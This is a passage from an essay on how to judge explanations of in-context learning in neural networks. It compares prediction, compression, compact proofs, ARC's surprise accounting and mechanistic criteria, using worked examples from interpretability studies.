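The researchers then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. In networks with one type of tracking head, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected if the heads helped apply it. In networks with another type, it strengthened the rule, so those heads predicted the behaviour but worked against it. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but behaviour on the new strings changed substantially, so an ablation study on familiar data would have missed most of the effect.

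Li and colleagues conclude that an interpretation can be useful for prediction without identifying a cause. They found the association by comparing many networks trained on a simple task with known rules, and a researcher with only one large language model cannot make that comparison.

### Whether prediction is explanation

The bracket experiment raises an old problem in the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. On their account, we explain an event by deriving it from general laws and particular conditions, and the same derivation, made beforehand, would have predicted it. This view, known as the symmetry thesis, implies that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel later defended the first claim more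 firmly than the second.

The flagpole case is a well-known objection to the second claim. One can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, and this explains why the shadow is that long. One can calculate the pole's height just as accurately from the shadow's length and the same angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The formula for memorizing and generalizing can also be used in reverse. A researcher could solve for the number of training steps from a network's outputs and its number of training tasks, but the outputs would not explain why training lasted that long.

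In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher Henk de Regt connects prediction with understanding but does not equate them. He argues that scientists need theories that are intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to scientists is that they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder. An oracle that always gave the right pressure would not provide this kind of understanding.

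By this criterion, accurate prediction is not enough. An exact copy of a language model would predict every answer the model gives, but it would be no easier to understand than the original. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues does better because a reader can see, without calculating anything, that adding training tasks should delay memorizing and that a network with a weaker bias towards simplicity should memorize sooner. The criterion also suggests why three fitted parameters are preferable to 900, even if both methods predict equally well.

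But de Regt's criterion does not rule out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow, because anyone can see without calculation that a longer shadow means a taller pole. Determining which explains the other requires predictions about interventions. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by moving a lamp leaves the pole unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula passes a test of this kind, because the switch to memorizing moved in the predicted direction when the researchers varied the number of training tasks. An explanation that attributed the nesting rule to the attention heads that worked against it would fail, because removing those heads' attention patterns made the rule stronger when it should have made it weaker.

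## Explanations shorter than the network

An exact copy of a language model does not explain the model because it only repeats it. Supporters of the compression standard therefore require an explanation to be shorter than the network, or at least easier to use.

One argument for the standard is that compression rarely happens by chance, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings to describe. In any fixed language, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description at least 11 bits shorter than the string itself. An explanation that shortens the description by thousands of bits therefore almost certainly captures a real regularity. The standard also discourages patching, since each exception a researcher adds to cover a failed prediction makes the explanation longer.

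Description length counts the bits in the explanation E plus the bits needed to record whatever behaviour B it leaves unexplained:

description length = L(E) + L(B | E)

If an explanation gives an outcome probability p, recording that outcome takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose a model labels 1,000 prompts "foo" or "bar", and the two are equally common. Without an explanation, each answer takes 1 bit to record, or 1,000 bits in total. If an explanation predicts each answer with 90 per cent confidence and gets 900 right, each answer it predicted correctly takes about 0.15 bits and each one it got wrong takes about 3.3, for a total of 469. That saves 531 bits, so the explanation shortens the full description only if it takes fewer than 531 bits to state.

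An exact copy of the network leaves nothing unexplained, but a copy of a model with four billion weights at 16 bits each takes 64 billion bits. A list of the model's answers to 1,000 prompts would be far shorter. Comparing the length of an explanation with the length of the network therefore makes sense only over a range of prompts too large to list.

### Why a learner can be shorter than what it learns

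The Markov chains that Gibson and colleagues used show where the savings come from. Each row of a chain's ten-by-ten table sums to 1, so nine numbers determine the row and 90 determine the table. At 8 bits a number, one chain takes 720 bits, so a predictor that memorizes 1,000 training chains has to store 720,000 bits.

The two-point generalizing predictor needs only its rule for counting transitions in the prompt. A program for this rule might be 100 characters (800 bits) long, and its length is the same for 1,000 training chains as for a million.

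Together, the functions that the rule returns are much longer than the rule itself. Each prompt produces its own table of 90 probabilities, so writing out the tables for 1,000 prompts again takes 720,000 bits. The extra information comes from the prompts, each a sequence of 256 states that can carry up to 850 bits. Anyone who has the rule and a prompt can work out the table, so an explanation of the learner doesn't need to list the learned functions. Explaining each function separately would make the explanation longer with every new prompt.

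The short counting rule is a good explanation only of a network that follows it. If a network has memorized 32 chains, the rule will predict its answers poorly. Including the chains' 32 tables adds 23,040 bits to the explanation, which is worthwhile if it reduces the bits needed to describe the unexplained behaviour by more than that.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) connects in-context learning to prequential coding, a compression method that encodes each item in a sequence using a predictor that has learned from the earlier items. Suppose state 3 is always followed by 7. Under the counting rule, which adds 1 to the count and 10 to the total, the first such transition has probability 1/10 and takes 3.3 bits to encode. The second has probability 2/11 and takes 2.5 bits, and the tenth takes only 0.9. All ten together take 16.5 bits, compared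 with 33.2 for a predictor that never learns. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (October 2026) uses the same idea to define the value of a context as the code length it saves.

Elmoznino and colleagues show that this total equals the loss that training minimises when a network predicts each item from the previous ones. Training therefore favours learners that pick up patterns from few examples. But this result concerns how well a network compresses its data, while an explanation has to compress the network. The full description length of the data also includes the description length of the learner, which could be very large for a transformer.

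### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much an interpretation shortens a proof about a network. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 9, 8, 5 and 3, the head would put about 77 per cent of its attention on the 9.

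The researchers turned this interpretation into a proof with two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any network of this design never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

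A proof that accuracy is at least zero takes no work but is uninformative. A brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and gives its exact accuracy. An interpretation of the network allows proofs between these extremes. For example, the researchers proved that the network must get the input 5, 3, 9, 8 right if it gets the right answer on every sequence that ends in 8, has 9 as its largest number and contains at most one other value, either 5 or 3. They therefore only had to check sequences with up to three distinct numbers, and for each set of numbers they assumed the worst possible order. The time this "cubic" proof takes grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

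Shorter proofs avoid checking every set of three by using the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for that group. Another variant replaces the head's table of attention scores with a simple approximation plus an allowance for error.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Values the interpretation leaves open |
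|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, approximate attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Making it another 16 times shorter lowers the proven accuracy by a further 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values open, so they used more of the interpretation. When a network fitted the interpretation better, with attention scores closer to the simple approximation, proofs of the same kind gave tighter bounds and established a higher accuracy.

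But the bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for bounding the sum of two quantities more tightly, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent, although the interpretation is the same.

The researchers describe a proof as a very harsh ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of a network with the worst values they could take, so small errors compound. In an example from the same team's slides, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), one quantity for a product of several matrices has an exact size of about 1.8, but bounding the matrices one at a time and combining the worst cases gives about 97. In a real network the errors mostly cancel, but perhaps nobody has a short argument for why.

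Errors compound more in deeper networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers as combinations of one shared set of features. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer. If a layer can multiply earlier errors by up to K and adds a new error of up to e, the new bound is K times the old one plus e. With K = 2 and e = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after the first layer, then 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 after the next three. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bound was informative for a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model.

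### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact proofs project, concluded that proof is too strict a demand for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) compares the problem to the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but one tenth is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern. ARC wants explanations of networks to work the same way, using whatever structure researchers have found, assuming there is no more, and changing if more turns up. ARC's explanation of this kind for the largest-number networks gave estimates much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs did, although such estimates, unlike proofs, can be wrong.

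On ARC's view, an explanation of a network amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how this differs from sampling, using a network that takes n bits as input, outputs 0 or 1, and outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the network's average output. A mechanistic estimate that starts at zero and uses no information about the structure rises only to 100/2ⁿ, because without that information there is no reason to assume that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. Reaching a mechanistic estimate of 1 requires an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

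Knowing the structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed for an estimate. Suppose a failure happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one failure. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take about three million samples.

ARC judges these estimates in two ways. One is to compare their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, uses the sum

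total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that one has to check for the explanation and that could have turned out otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation. ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

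| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation works because the two patterns together make one half of the circuit the exact opposite of the other, and "X or not X" is always true. The explanation in the third row saves almost nothing, so this measure can make a half-finished explanation look of little value.

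Surprise accounting resembles description length, but it measures how well someone has explained the circuit. The shortest description of this circuit's behaviour is "always TRUE", which takes a few bits and doesn't explain why these particular gates produce that behaviour.

ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. This is fairer than requiring a short explanation in every case. If a network has memorized unrelated facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

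### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a test for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The family that ARC has studied longest consists of recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden values.

The smallest one that ARC describes in detail handles two numbers with ten parameters. It makes about one error in 13,000. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which shows what the trained network approximates. After reading x₀ and x₁, its two hidden values are

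max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁)

If the numbers are 5 and 3, the hidden values are 0 and 2. The second hidden value is larger, so the network outputs the second position, which holds the 3.

The trained network's weights are slightly uneven. In some cases it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ agree only to about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes when x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate very close to the measured one. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. The explanation takes about 40 bits, whereas the network's ten parameters would take 320 at ordinary 32-bit precision. Of the 40 bits, 14 are for checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 for confirming that two pairs are nearly equal. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation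 that went into the network, and so considers the network fully understood.

The largest network ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters and handles three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. Even for a network this small, checking every case separately would take too much work to count as an explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar cases together.

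The next network that ARC worked on seriously has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC found what five of its 16 hidden values do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track what the largest would be if one particular number were left out. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden values, that is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 hidden values depend densely on one another, and ARC could not match most of that network's parts to those of its own design. ARC did not get a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy from its weights. It thinks that even matching random sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

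ARC argues that researchers will need to find networks of a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand language models. That seems right for full understanding in this sense, which has to explain the network's errors as well as its successes. It is less clear for more modest aims, because a tiny network has to fit its whole computation into a few shared values, while parts of a larger one may be easier to separate.

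ARC has had more success with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) calculates the average output of networks with random weights by following the distribution of values from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It relies on random weights, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. ARC has since announced a public contest to improve these algorithms, also for random networks.

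### How firm a measure length is

The number of bits in an explanation depends on the language it is written in. In the circuit example, the observation that the last gate was an OR took 1 bit because ARC considered only two kinds of gate. It would have taken 4 bits if all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely. Wurgaft and colleagues ran into this problem when they had to multiply the code size of one predictor by five to fit their results. A language could even have a one-letter word for "Qwen3-4B-Base", which would make an exact copy of the model the shortest explanation.

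The usual defence is that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one into the other. That amount is negligible for a model that takes 64 billion bits, but it could exceed the entire length of a 40-bit explanation. Researchers can prevent the worst abuses by choosing the language before they study the network, but small differences in length between two explanations will still mean little.

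Another difficulty is that no program can find the shortest description of every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with no description under a million bits. But that short program would be a description of the string, and far less than a million bits long, which is a contradiction.

The requirement that an explanation be shorter than the network is still usable, because anyone who finds such an explanation can measure its length. But researchers generally can't prove that no shorter explanation exists, so a failure to compress a network is weak evidence that trained networks are incompressible.

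The most serious objection is that a description can be very short and still explain nothing. The code that Gibson and colleagues used to generate their data and train their network, together with the random seeds, could in principle recreate the network exactly. The code and seeds would probably be shorter than the weights and would predict every output, but a reader would learn nothing from them about induction heads or task vectors. A 2026 overview of ARC's research gives the similar example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without human games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine everything about it.

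Counting computing time as well as length solves much of this problem. Recreating the Markov network means repeating a million training steps, so the code is short but slow to run. Work on compact proofs already counts operations, and ARC compares its estimates with sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The overview also suggests describing a network by a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC has not worked this out in detail, and the overview acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type".

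An explanation doesn't have to be short if the computation needed to use it matters more than its length. ARC says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. Such an explanation may be enough to calculate the risk of a rare failure, but accepting it means giving up de Regt's requirement that scientists be able to see a theory's consequences for themselves.

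A short explanation can also state the answer without explaining it. If the aim is to estimate a network's accuracy, "95.3 per cent" is brief, correct and needs little computation. ARC therefore requires one explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions, so that a list of the answers would be too long. For an in-context learner, each question could be what its expected loss is after a different set of demonstrations. The list would then grow with the number of prompts, as the stored tables grew with the number of chains, but an explanation of how the learner works would not.

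### No accounting yet for an in-context learner

Nobody appears to have published a compact proof about an in-context learner or applied surprise accounting to one. The compact proofs so far cover networks that find the largest number, do modular addition or compute group operations, which generalize addition. These networks apply a rule fixed in training rather than learning a new one from the prompt. In 2024, Topos Institute listed induction heads, but only as a possible test case for the problem that proofs grow exponentially with the number of layers.

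The Markov network would be a natural place to start. A proof might show that its loss on sequences from any chain exceeds the counting rule's by at most a small margin. Gross and colleagues say that moving from accuracy to this kind of loss takes only a little work. Checking every sequence is infeasible because there are 10²⁵⁶ sequences of 256 states, so any proof would have to use the structure of the circuit. But the circuit needs two attention layers and the network also has MLPs, while the 2024 proofs covered one layer and no MLPs.

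A mechanistic estimate requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which is a further problem for language models. AlgZoo's inputs are random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, but no comparable formula exists for the prompts people write. According to the overview of ARC's research, ARC has spent very little time on real data.

In Gao and Gao's circuit, picking out 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads takes about 740 bits, and two 8-bit constants for each of the 140 heads in their attention formula take another 2,240. That total of roughly 3,000 bits is tiny compared with the 64 billion bits of the model's weights. But the circuit relies on the model's early layers to tell complaints from compliments, so the weights of those layers also belong in the explanation unless someone describes that step more briefly. A full count would also include the bits needed to record where the circuit's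 answers differ from the model's, which nobody has counted.

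## When an explanation meets one standard and fails another

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues predicts how a small network's behaviour changes over training, using three fitted numbers and none of the network's weights. Someone who values prediction or brevity will count it as a good explanation, but someone who demands causal completeness will say it explains nothing yet, because it names no component that a researcher could ablate. They can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what an explanation has to do.

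### Whether an explanation has to look inside

Philosophers of biology have had a similar argument. Mechanists hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism behind it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, compares several definitions and finds that they largely agree that a mechanism is a physical system of organised parts whose interactions bring about or make up the phenomenon. On this view, an equation that only relates inputs to outputs describes the phenomenon without explaining it. For example, a formula fitted to a harbour's tide records can predict high water without representing the moon's pull on the sea.

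A careful version of the mechanist view is that more relevant details make an explanation better, where a detail is relevant if it makes a difference to the thing being explained. On the labelling prompt, a head that raises "foo" and "bar" equally helps explain why the model answers with a label at all, but not why it prefers "bar". Some critics took mechanists to mean that more detail of any kind is always better, which would make a complete list of a language model's weights the best explanation of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, denies holding this view. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details.

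Other philosophers think that omitting details can improve the explanation itself. *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (Levy and Bechtel, 2013) argues that scientists sometimes explain a system by its pattern of causal connections and leave out the specifics of the parts. Suppose A switches on B, and C needs both A and B. A brief burst of A ends before B has built up, so C responds only when A lasts. This is true whether the parts are genes or electrical switches, and describing their chemistry would not make the reason clearer. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) likewise argues that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation need not include as much detail as possible.

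Induction heads fit this pattern well because the same two-step arrangement occurs in models with very different weights. But this kind of abstraction still describes the parts and how they connect, which the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues does not.

The formula is better defended as a claim about how training shaped the network. It helps to explain why a network came to memorize, but not how the finished network turns a prompt into an answer. If the network's output lies halfway between those of the two ideal predictors, the formula is consistent with two circuits whose outputs add up and with one circuit that computes something in between.

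Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In their example, temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds that permanently lose the region later recover their song. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits downstream, so the silencing experiment alone would have exaggerated the region's role. A causal explanation therefore also has to make predictions. Hu and colleagues advise stating which operation a component performs, then working out which other quantities should change under an intervention and which should not.

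### An exact identity for the effect of context

An explanation can also be perfectly accurate and still say very little. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that demonstrations affect a transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP) exactly as a certain change to the MLP's weights would. In the simplest version, which leaves out the residual stream, let g be the attention layer's output at the query when the prompt includes the demonstrations. Let a be its output when the query stands alone. The MLP begins by multiplying g by a weight matrix W. Multiplying a by W + ΔW gives the same result, where

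ΔW = W(g − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This holds because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so multiplying ΔW by a gives W(g − a), and adding Wa gives Wg. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It also has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change to W that gives this result.

For example, let W = (3, 1), a = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2). With the demonstrations, the result is Wg = 3 + 2 = 5. Without them, it is Wa = 3. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the new weights (5, 1) produce 5 from the query alone.

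This seems to explain how a model can learn while its weights stay frozen. But calculating ΔW requires g, the attention layer's output after reading the demonstrations, so anyone who has g has already run the part of the block that uses the demonstrations. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware never performs the equivalent computation, and that measuring the effect of the context means comparing two runs.

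The identity also holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, and for recurrent networks as well as attention. Since it holds both for networks that learn well from their prompts and for networks that learn nothing from them, it cannot explain the difference between the two. Gao and Gao's proof about copying the keys and values of label tokens has the same limitation.

Another problem is that ΔW depends on the query. Suppose that after the same demonstrations a different query has a = (0, 1) and g = (4, 1). The correct result is 13. The weights (5, 1) from the previous query give 1, which is no better than the original weights. This query needs a change of (0, 12) instead. Each ΔW accounts for only one answer, so it does not describe the learned function or the learner.

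Dherin and colleagues show that as the context grows token by token, W changes in steps that have the form of gradient descent. They also say that this form is a matter of algebra, because one can write any sequence of changes this way by choosing a new loss function for each step. For example, one could write the changes in a bank balance that goes from 100 to 105 to 90 as gradient descent.

Numerical checks add little to a proved identity. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two computations agreed to about 10⁻⁶, which mainly confirms that rounding errors stay small. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the identity to all token positions and blocks, and to layer normalisation, and again found a close match. In later blocks, however, the query's vector already contains information from the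 demonstrations, and the weight change for each block accounts only for what that block's attention layer adds.

Other experiments by Dherin and colleagues are more informative because they could have failed. They fine-tuned the MLP on the demonstrations by ordinary gradient descent, and the resulting weight changes pointed in much the same direction as ΔW and reduced the error similarly. They also looked for a single change to W that works for every query after the same demonstrations. They fitted it on up to 100 queries and tested it on 100 others, and it matched the model's normal output better when fitted on more queries. Such a change would describe the learned function, much as a task vector does, and the identity does not guarantee that a good one exists. But the test used a one-layer transformer on linear regression, so it is weak evidence about language models.

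Gao and Gao's attention formula is far less accurate than the identity, but it yields a testable prediction about longer prompts, which turned out to be wrong. The identity is exact, but that counts for little because no prompt could show it to be wrong.

### Many explanations for one network

People who ask which algorithm a network uses usually assume that there is one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

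They first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These sub-networks had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, where a reading treats every neuron as a logic gate. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out the steps. They counted a match only if swapping values between runs always had the effect expected from the algorithm. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

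The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but the benefit levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

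These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an interpretation has very little to fit. The 85 sub-networks also only had to work when run alone. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which compares the circuit with the full model under further ablations, would probably reject many of them. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

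Intervention tests become even less selective when researchers can read the activations however they like. The value of one step may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often transform the activations with an invertible map, swap some of the transformed values and then reverse the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, such as every layer retaining all the information about the input. Roughly speaking, the map can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer.

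This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to fit an algorithm to Pythia models with random weights. The algorithm was for the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The fit was perfect, although those models cannot do the task.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear fit improved during training at about the same pace as the model's performance. But this remedy assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. Another remedy is to test the map on new cases. A map that Sutter and colleagues fitted on one set of names did badly on another. Much of the intervention evidence about in-context learning avoids the problem, because the researchers copied whole vectors without fitting a map, as Gibson and colleagues did with their task vector.

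Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that one network can have many explanations and ask instead whether two networks share one. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test creates variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then compares the hidden vectors. The score is close to 1 if the two models differ no more than a model differs from its own variants, and close to 0 if they reliably differ more.

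Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting methods scored 0.01 against counting methods. On the "Mary" task, scores were high within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and averaged 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. They also tried an in-context task in which GPT-2 is given examples such as "tree:noun" and must name the part of speech of a new word. GPT-2's processing on this task resembled the way it predicts full stops and closing brackets more than the way it predicts tokens in general.

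If the test proves reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. But they need to know each circuit before they can alter the rest of the model, so mistakes about the circuit will affect the test. The test's result also depends on the level of description. A full list of weights describes only one model, but an explanation that compresses a great deal will fit many different networks. "It maps prompts to answers," for example, is true of every language model.

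Having several explanations is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Having both does not leave the motion of the planets unexplained. An explanation of in-context learning shouldn't have to be unique if its rivals make the same predictions for every prompt and every intervention. If their predictions differ for some intervention, researchers should carry it out.

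### Weighing several virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. The paper proposes a pluralist framework for choosing between explanations. Under this framework, a valid mechanistic explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions. Among valid explanations, researchers should prefer those with more "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, an appeal to general laws, and the ability to explain many observations together.

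Another virtue is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation E as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. Accuracy here is the probability that E gives to the observed data. If both terms are in bits, the score is the description length with its sign reversed, so the compression standard reappears as one virtue among several. Success on new data corresponds to the prediction standard. The demand for a causal chain is stricter than the others, because an explanation without one is not valid. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would fail at that point, however well it predicts. The identity of Dherin and colleagues would also fail, because it makes no prediction that could turn out false.

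In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's comparison of methods, compact proofs do best overall, while circuits do well on accuracy and testability but poorly on unification, because most studies treat each task separately. This criticism of circuits is fair for work on in-context learning, where Gao and Gao's circuit for labelling and Wessel's circuit for word patterns remain separate accounts.

The main objection to pluralism is that it never settles whether an explanation is adequate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues can conflict, that their list may be incomplete and that no list of criteria could be sufficient. Without fixed weights or thresholds, a critic can reject any explanation because it lacks some virtue, and a supporter can defend almost any explanation by pointing to another. For example, Gao and Gao's circuit retrieves the right label but gets the model's confidence wrong, so a supporter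 and a critic can each cite a true fact about it.

Pluralists can reply that they only aim to say which of two explanations is better, which requires no threshold, at least when one is both simpler and more accurate. But the question of whether in-context learning is still a black box does not compare two explanations. Answering it requires deciding how much of each virtue is enough, preferably before seeing the results. That decision has to depend on the explanation's purpose, which Méloux and colleagues also suggest stating explicitly.

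### The main accounts compared

The table applies the four standards to six accounts of in-context learning. "Open" means that nobody has done the necessary test or count.

| Account | Marr's three levels | Causal completeness | Prediction | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for memorizing and generalizing (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Partly met: it gives ideal predictors and a reason to switch between them, but no circuit. | Not met: it names no components to ablate. | Largely met: it works for held-back training conditions, less well for the longest runs. | Largely met: it has three fitted numbers, but the memorizing predictor must store every training task. |
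| Markov-chain circuits (Gibson and colleagues) | Met: each main phase has a predictor, a procedure and a circuit. | Partly met: the memorizing circuit works for 32 chains but performs poorly for 64 and 128. | Partly met: interventions on training moved the threshold as expected, but a formula for timing failed in networks like the main one. | Open: the generalizing rule is short, but nobody has counted the unexplained remainder. |
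| Circuit for labelling sentences (Gao and Gao) | Largely met: it links a lookup procedure to particular heads, but half of the gate signal has no known source. | Partly met: the 189 heads favour the right label but more than double the margin for "foo" and "bar". | Partly met: it correctly predicted when small networks would form a gate, but its attention formula failed on 18 demonstrations. | Open: the list of heads and constants is short but leaves out how early layers classify sentences. |
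| Function vectors (Todd and colleagues) | Partly met: they show where the model encodes a task, but not how it forms or uses the code. | Partly met: adding the vector restores most of the accuracy, but the rest of the network is still running. | Partly met: the vectors work in new contexts, but combining them succeeds only for some tasks. | Open: each vector is short, but the procedure it triggers remains in the weights. |
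| Gradient descent for regression (von Oswald and colleagues) | Met for one linear layer, where the weights match the algorithm. Disputed for deep transformers. | Strong for one layer, where trained and constructed weights are interchangeable. Open for deep transformers, where most evidence comes from outputs and probes. | Partly met: one layer behaves as predicted on wider inputs, but plain gradient descent cannot explain why deep transformers fail in unfamiliar directions. | Largely met for one layer, which needs only a step size. Open for deep transformers. |
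| Context as a weight change (Dherin and colleagues) | Not met: it holds for random weights, so it identifies neither a task nor a procedure. | Not met: it reproduces the output exactly but does not identify which components matter. | Not met: calculating the change requires running the attention layer on the demonstrations. | Not met: every query needs a new change. |

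## Arguments that in-context learning cannot be fully explained

None of the six accounts compared above fully meets all four standards. Better methods may close some of the gaps, but several researchers argue that other gaps are permanent.

### Networks that may have no short description

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare a network's code with its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students who read the code understand how the network learns. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them, but nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

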